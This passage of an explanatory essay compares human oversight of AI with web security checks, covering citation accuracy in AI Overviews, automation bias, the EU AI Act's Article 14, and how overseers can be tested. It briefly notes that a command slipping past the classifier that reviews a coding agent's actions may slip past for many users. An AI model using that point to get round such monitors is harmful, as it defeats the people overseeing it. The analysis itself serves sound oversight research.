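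The newer experiment had no group with links, so it doesn't prove that people read evidence more often when it is in the same window. Participants were also asked to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use, which gave them a reason to read the evidence. Still, opening a box in the same window is less trouble than visiting another site. People used the evidence less when the AI also explained its verdict in words.

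The order of the evidence matters too. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could reveal sentences of evidence one at a time. When the sentences came in order of usefulness, people verified claims successfully 94% of the time after reading 2.5 sentences on average. With a preselected set of sentences, they succeeded 74% of the time and read 3.9 sentences on average.

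Faster checks aren't always better. *HoT* (2025) reports that highlighting the supporting facts in an AI's answer cut checking time by nearly 25%, but the highlights may have led people to trust wrong answers. An excerpt from a source can mislead in the same way if the AI that wrote the answer also chose it. Software can check that a quotation appears word for word in the source, so the reader only has to judge whether it supports the claim.

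Even so, a long answer may need dozens of these judgments. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM link statements to their sources but don't show which statements are most likely to be wrong.

### Fewer, larger checks

Each check can also cover more. When Meta announced WhatsApp's key transparency, it noted that a group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, each with its own code to compare. At one minute per pair, comparing them all would take more than 80 hours, and anyone who got a new phone would have to compare codes with everyone again.

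Apple reduced the work for people who still want to compare codes by hand. Each iMessage user has an account key that signs the keys of all her devices, so two friends who have compared codes once don't have to do it again when one of them buys a tablet.

An AI agent's plan also combines many decisions into one, since the user can review the plan before the agent carries out dozens of commands. But participants in Ghosh's experiment often accepted faulty plans and drafts, and having fewer prompts didn't help people in Yan's experiment with an imaginary assistant. Combining decisions also makes each one matter more. Someone who approves 50 commands separately has 50 chances to notice a problem, even if she wastes most of them.

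### What automatic checks cost

People who rely on an automatic check have to trust whoever runs it. Fischer and colleagues explain that WhatsApp's users must still trust the app, whose code isn't public, and must now also place some trust in the auditor. WhatsApp decides whose signatures its app accepts. If the outside service goes down, every check fails, even though WhatsApp isn't at fault.

The Next Web raises the concern that auditing is concentrated in one company, because Cloudflare audits the key logs of both WhatsApp and Signal. It also audits Messenger's, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025). Signal limits the danger by requiring three auditors to sign, so one dishonest auditor can't get a second log accepted on its own. But any one of them can disrupt the system by failing to sign for more than a week.

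Automatic checks also make the same mistake for everyone. Suppose a forged bank page reaches 1,000 people, each with a 20% chance of spotting it. About 200 will notice, and some of them will probably tell the bank. A filter that blocks 99% of forgeries protects people far better on average, but if it misses this page, it misses it for all 1,000. A forger can also test pages against the filter before sending them out. The classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but a command that gets past it once may get past it for many users.

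People may also lose the ability to do a check once it is automated. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which automating decisions made people complacent and less aware of the situation, so they were worse at recovering from errors. Signal advises users to compare safety numbers by hand when its automatic check doesn't work. Few people learned to do this when it was the only method, and users now have even less reason to learn. Planted test cases, like the fake weapons in airport X-rays, can keep professional checkers in practice, but they take some of the time that automation saves.

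## How does overseeing AI differ from checking a website?

A browser can check whether a certificate is valid, and a phone can check whether a key is in a log. No software can tell with the same certainty whether an AI's medical advice is sound or its plan sensible, so people still have to do some of that checking. Much of the evidence about how people check comes from studies of padlocks, warnings and fingerprints. Overseeing AI is sometimes easier than checking these and sometimes harder.

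### How often something is wrong

Attacks on web connections are rare, but mistakes in AI answers are common. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,610 health questions to Google in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. For 2,065 of the questions that produced an overview, doctors had specified in advance an inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22% made such a claim. This figure is rough because an AI model did the grading and the questions were longer than most searches.

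Agnoli and colleagues also used a classifier called HallOumi to flag statements that the cited pages didn't support. They compared its verdicts with people's on 100 statements. The counts below follow from the totals they report.

| | Page doesn't support the statement | Page supports it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 51 | 54 |
| Total | 33 | 67 | 100 |

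HallOumi's detection rate was therefore 30 out of 33, or 91%, and its false-alarm rate was 16 out of 67, or 24%. A browser warning that went off on a quarter of harmless pages would be useless. But after correcting for the classifier's errors, the researchers estimate that 43.3% of all the cited statements lacked support. The formula used earlier for security warnings then gives

P(unsupported | flag) = 0.433 × 0.909 / (0.433 × 0.909 + 0.567 × 0.239) ≈ 0.74.

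About three in four flags would be correct. The table shows how the same classifier would perform at other base rates if its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

| Material | Base rate | Flags that are right | Unflagged items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overviews on health questions | 43.3% | 74% | 8% |
| Overviews on trending searches | 11.0% | 32% | 1.5% |
| The same, on the most generous assumption | 5.3% | 18% | 0.7% |
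| Web visits, if 1 in 10,000 is an attack | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.001% |

The middle rows use figures from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which checked 98,020 claims in overviews from March and April 2026. It found no consistent support in the cited pages for 11.0% of the claims. The researchers couldn't read the social media pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in those overviews, the figure would fall to 5.3%.

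Xu and colleagues found about 5% of claims on health topics unsupported, far below the 43% for the health questions. They used trending searches, checked each claim against every page the overview cited, and had a different model judge the results. The rate depends on the questions and the method, so no single error rate describes AI answers in general.

A high base rate makes each flag more informative but also produces more flags. At HallOumi's rates, the average health overview would have nearly two flags, and people who see them on almost every answer may stop reading them. The advantage doesn't extend to everything AI does. Dangerous commands from a coding agent are probably rare, so a person approving the agent's commands has the same problem as someone screening luggage.

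### Who produces the signal

A website can't change the result of the browser's certificate check, but an AI system that writes an answer often chooses the citations too, and may supply its own confidence score.

The citations are often poor. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), only 30% to 46% of chatbots' claims were supported by the citation directly after them. Some of the other claims had support elsewhere, including in search results the chatbot had found but not cited. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an evaluation of "deep research" agents, which search many sources and write long reports. The agents' citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

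Checking that a source exists is much easier than checking that it supports a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real papers by three AI models answering biomedical questions. An AI judge found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full papers.

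In the health study, the share of an overview's statements that its sources supported had almost no correlation with the overview's score for accuracy and completeness (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. For shorter questions, there was a weak correlation (0.06). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the AI may answer mainly from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, but they couldn't test either explanation.

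The cited page may not be independent of AI either. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a study in which a detector labeled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes. An AI-written page can be correct, but it may also repeat another AI's error.

Still, a citation has an advantage over a padlock because it leads to evidence that others can examine. Agnoli and colleagues tested Google's citations without Google's help. Confidence figures are harder to test for an outsider, who needs many answers and has to know which were correct.

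### Whether there is a right answer

Medical advice is harder to check than a website's certificate. When doctors judged whether AI answers met written criteria, their agreement with one another was only 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI grader agreed with the doctors slightly more, at 0.707.

Checking each statement in an answer also can't reveal what the answer leaves out. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the health overviews lost, and errors for 11%. A patient would have to notice that a caution is missing when she may never have heard of it, which is harder than noticing that a familiar picture is missing from a bank's page.

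Even the narrower question of whether a page supports a claim can have an answer that changes over time. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims about climate, mostly because the searches included weather forecasts. Those pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them, so a temperature that was right when Google displayed it later looked wrong.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price also point out that organizations often adopt software because it is supposed to decide better than people, and then ask people to catch its mistakes.

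But an overseer may know something that the software doesn't. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate without being better at statistics than the software. Visitors to a website seldom have such knowledge about its certificate.

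### When overseers find out

Someone who clicks through a certificate warning may never learn whether the warning was real. A person overseeing an AI sometimes learns of a mistake quickly, for example when a program the AI wrote crashes. But a manager who follows software's advice to reject a job applicant won't see how well the applicant would have done the job. A reader who sees only an AI Overview also can't tell when it contradicts its source. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 2.7% of the claims contradicted their source.

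Michigan's unemployment agency did particular damage by acting without feedback. Its software, MIDAS, accused people of fraud and sent them questionnaires, often through mailboxes they didn't check. If they didn't reply, the state began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, even though silence could have meant that they hadn't received the message. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of the accusations wrong.

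When people can check the evidence, frequent errors make it easier to learn how far to trust a system. If 11% of claims in AI overviews are unsupported, someone who checks one claim in each of 20 overviews has about a 90% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. If 1 in 10,000 web visits is an attack, someone who makes 20 visits has a 0.2% chance of encountering one. People can therefore learn more about how far to trust AI answers from a few spot checks than they would learn about certificates from years of browsing.

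### Who is harmed and who is blamed

A person who trusts a forged bank page usually risks her own money, though her bank may refund it. Someone who follows bad health advice from a chatbot also bears the harm herself. But when a caseworker approves a false accusation of fraud, the harm falls on the accused, who never saw the evidence the caseworker could have checked. By Herley's reasoning, the caseworker has even less reason than a web user to spend time checking, unless her employer gives her one.

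Blame may not provide that reason, because it can fall on people who had little chance of preventing the harm. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. A notice showed which station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realized the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

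They also cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found that the automated flight controls had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled regulators about the controls, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information. In both cases, blaming the operators diverted attention from a design that could fail again.

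### What Article 14 asks for

Despite these difficulties, many laws rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some kinds of public administration. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant doesn't count as high-risk merely because it makes mistakes.

According to the official text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems "effectively", with the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The company that provides a system must make it possible for the overseers to:

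- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches half the false matches and their mistakes are independent, they catch 75% together. The second person adds little if both tend to fall for the same resemblances. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can be especially harmful in their work.

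Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment extending the deadlines for high-risk systems came into force on July 27, 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses that the law lists, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The deadlines were extended partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one standard, on companies' quality management, was ready.

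The requirement about automation bias is that people be aware of it, but awareness may not change what they do. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača in which warnings about an algorithm's accuracy had limited effects. In Wu's survey, developers who had heard of problems with AI agents were no more careful than the others.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A software company can explain the bias in a manual, but the employer decides how many cases an overseer must review in an hour. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (Hindi, 2025).

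### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, so the policies make faulty software seem acceptable without fixing it and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the people who use it. One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false match by facial recognition software.

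He argues that overseers miss things, and also that human review can leave people worse off even if it catches some errors. A weak check can still be better than none if nothing else changes, but the promise of review can persuade an agency to adopt software it would otherwise have rejected.

The Michigan case can support either side. Of the fraud accusations that a person reviewed and let through, 44% were wrong, compared with 93% of those that nobody reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed, but the gap suggests that the reviewers helped, even though they missed many false accusations. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Green could reasonably ask why an agency should use software that makes so many false accusations at all.

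He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Much of the checking would therefore happen while people can still reject the whole system, but this depends on the agency's evidence being honest and on the public having the time and expertise to examine it.

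### What else a reviewer is for

Crootof and colleagues agree that human overseers are often ineffective, but argue that catching errors is only one reason to have them. They list nine roles, including explaining decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and stopping it in an emergency. Because a policy can fail at one role and succeed at another, they want lawmakers to specify which roles the overseer is meant to fill.

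People can stop a system without spotting every mistake it makes. If complaints about a benefits program suddenly triple, an official can suspend it before knowing which decisions were wrong. But she needs to see the complaints and have the authority to act on them.

Appeals also differ from routine review because a larger share of the cases reviewed are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that half of the people wrongly treated appeal, along with 4% of everyone else. A reviewer then gets 63 cases, of which 25, or about 40%, are wrong, compared with 5% of the 1,000 cases in a routine review. The people appealing can also supply facts that the software never had. But appeals don't help the other 25 people wrongly treated, who may not know that they can appeal or even that anyone has made a decision about them.

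These replies justify keeping people involved, but they don't fully answer Green where a law relies on people to prevent harm, which is the stated aim of Article 14. An official who takes responsibility for a wrong decision may make the system more accountable, but the decision is still wrong.

### Testing whether oversight works

Institutions can test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. In the first, an auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes few resources, but an overseer could satisfy every item and still approve every error. The second is to have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure how many bad outputs they catch and correctly override.

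Such tests take expertise and time. To measure its overseers' detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, an organization needs roughly 100 errors if the overseers catch around half of them. At a realistic rate of 1 error in 100 cases, the overseers must review 10,000 cases. The organization could plant errors more often, but people find a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the test would overstate the overseers' usual detection rate. The organization would also have to decide when to repeat the test, since new software or staff could change the result.

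The overseer at the screen can share the work with others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes dividing it among an operator who watches individual outputs, an expert who reviews borderline cases and developers who look for patterns over time. Developers may notice, for example, that a system rejects far more applicants from one district, even if no single rejection looks wrong.

For some harms, though, there are no agreed right answers to test overseers against. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which can't all be satisfied at once. Before anyone can measure whether overseers catch unfair decisions, someone has to choose what counts as unfair. The researchers warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could pass as compliant.
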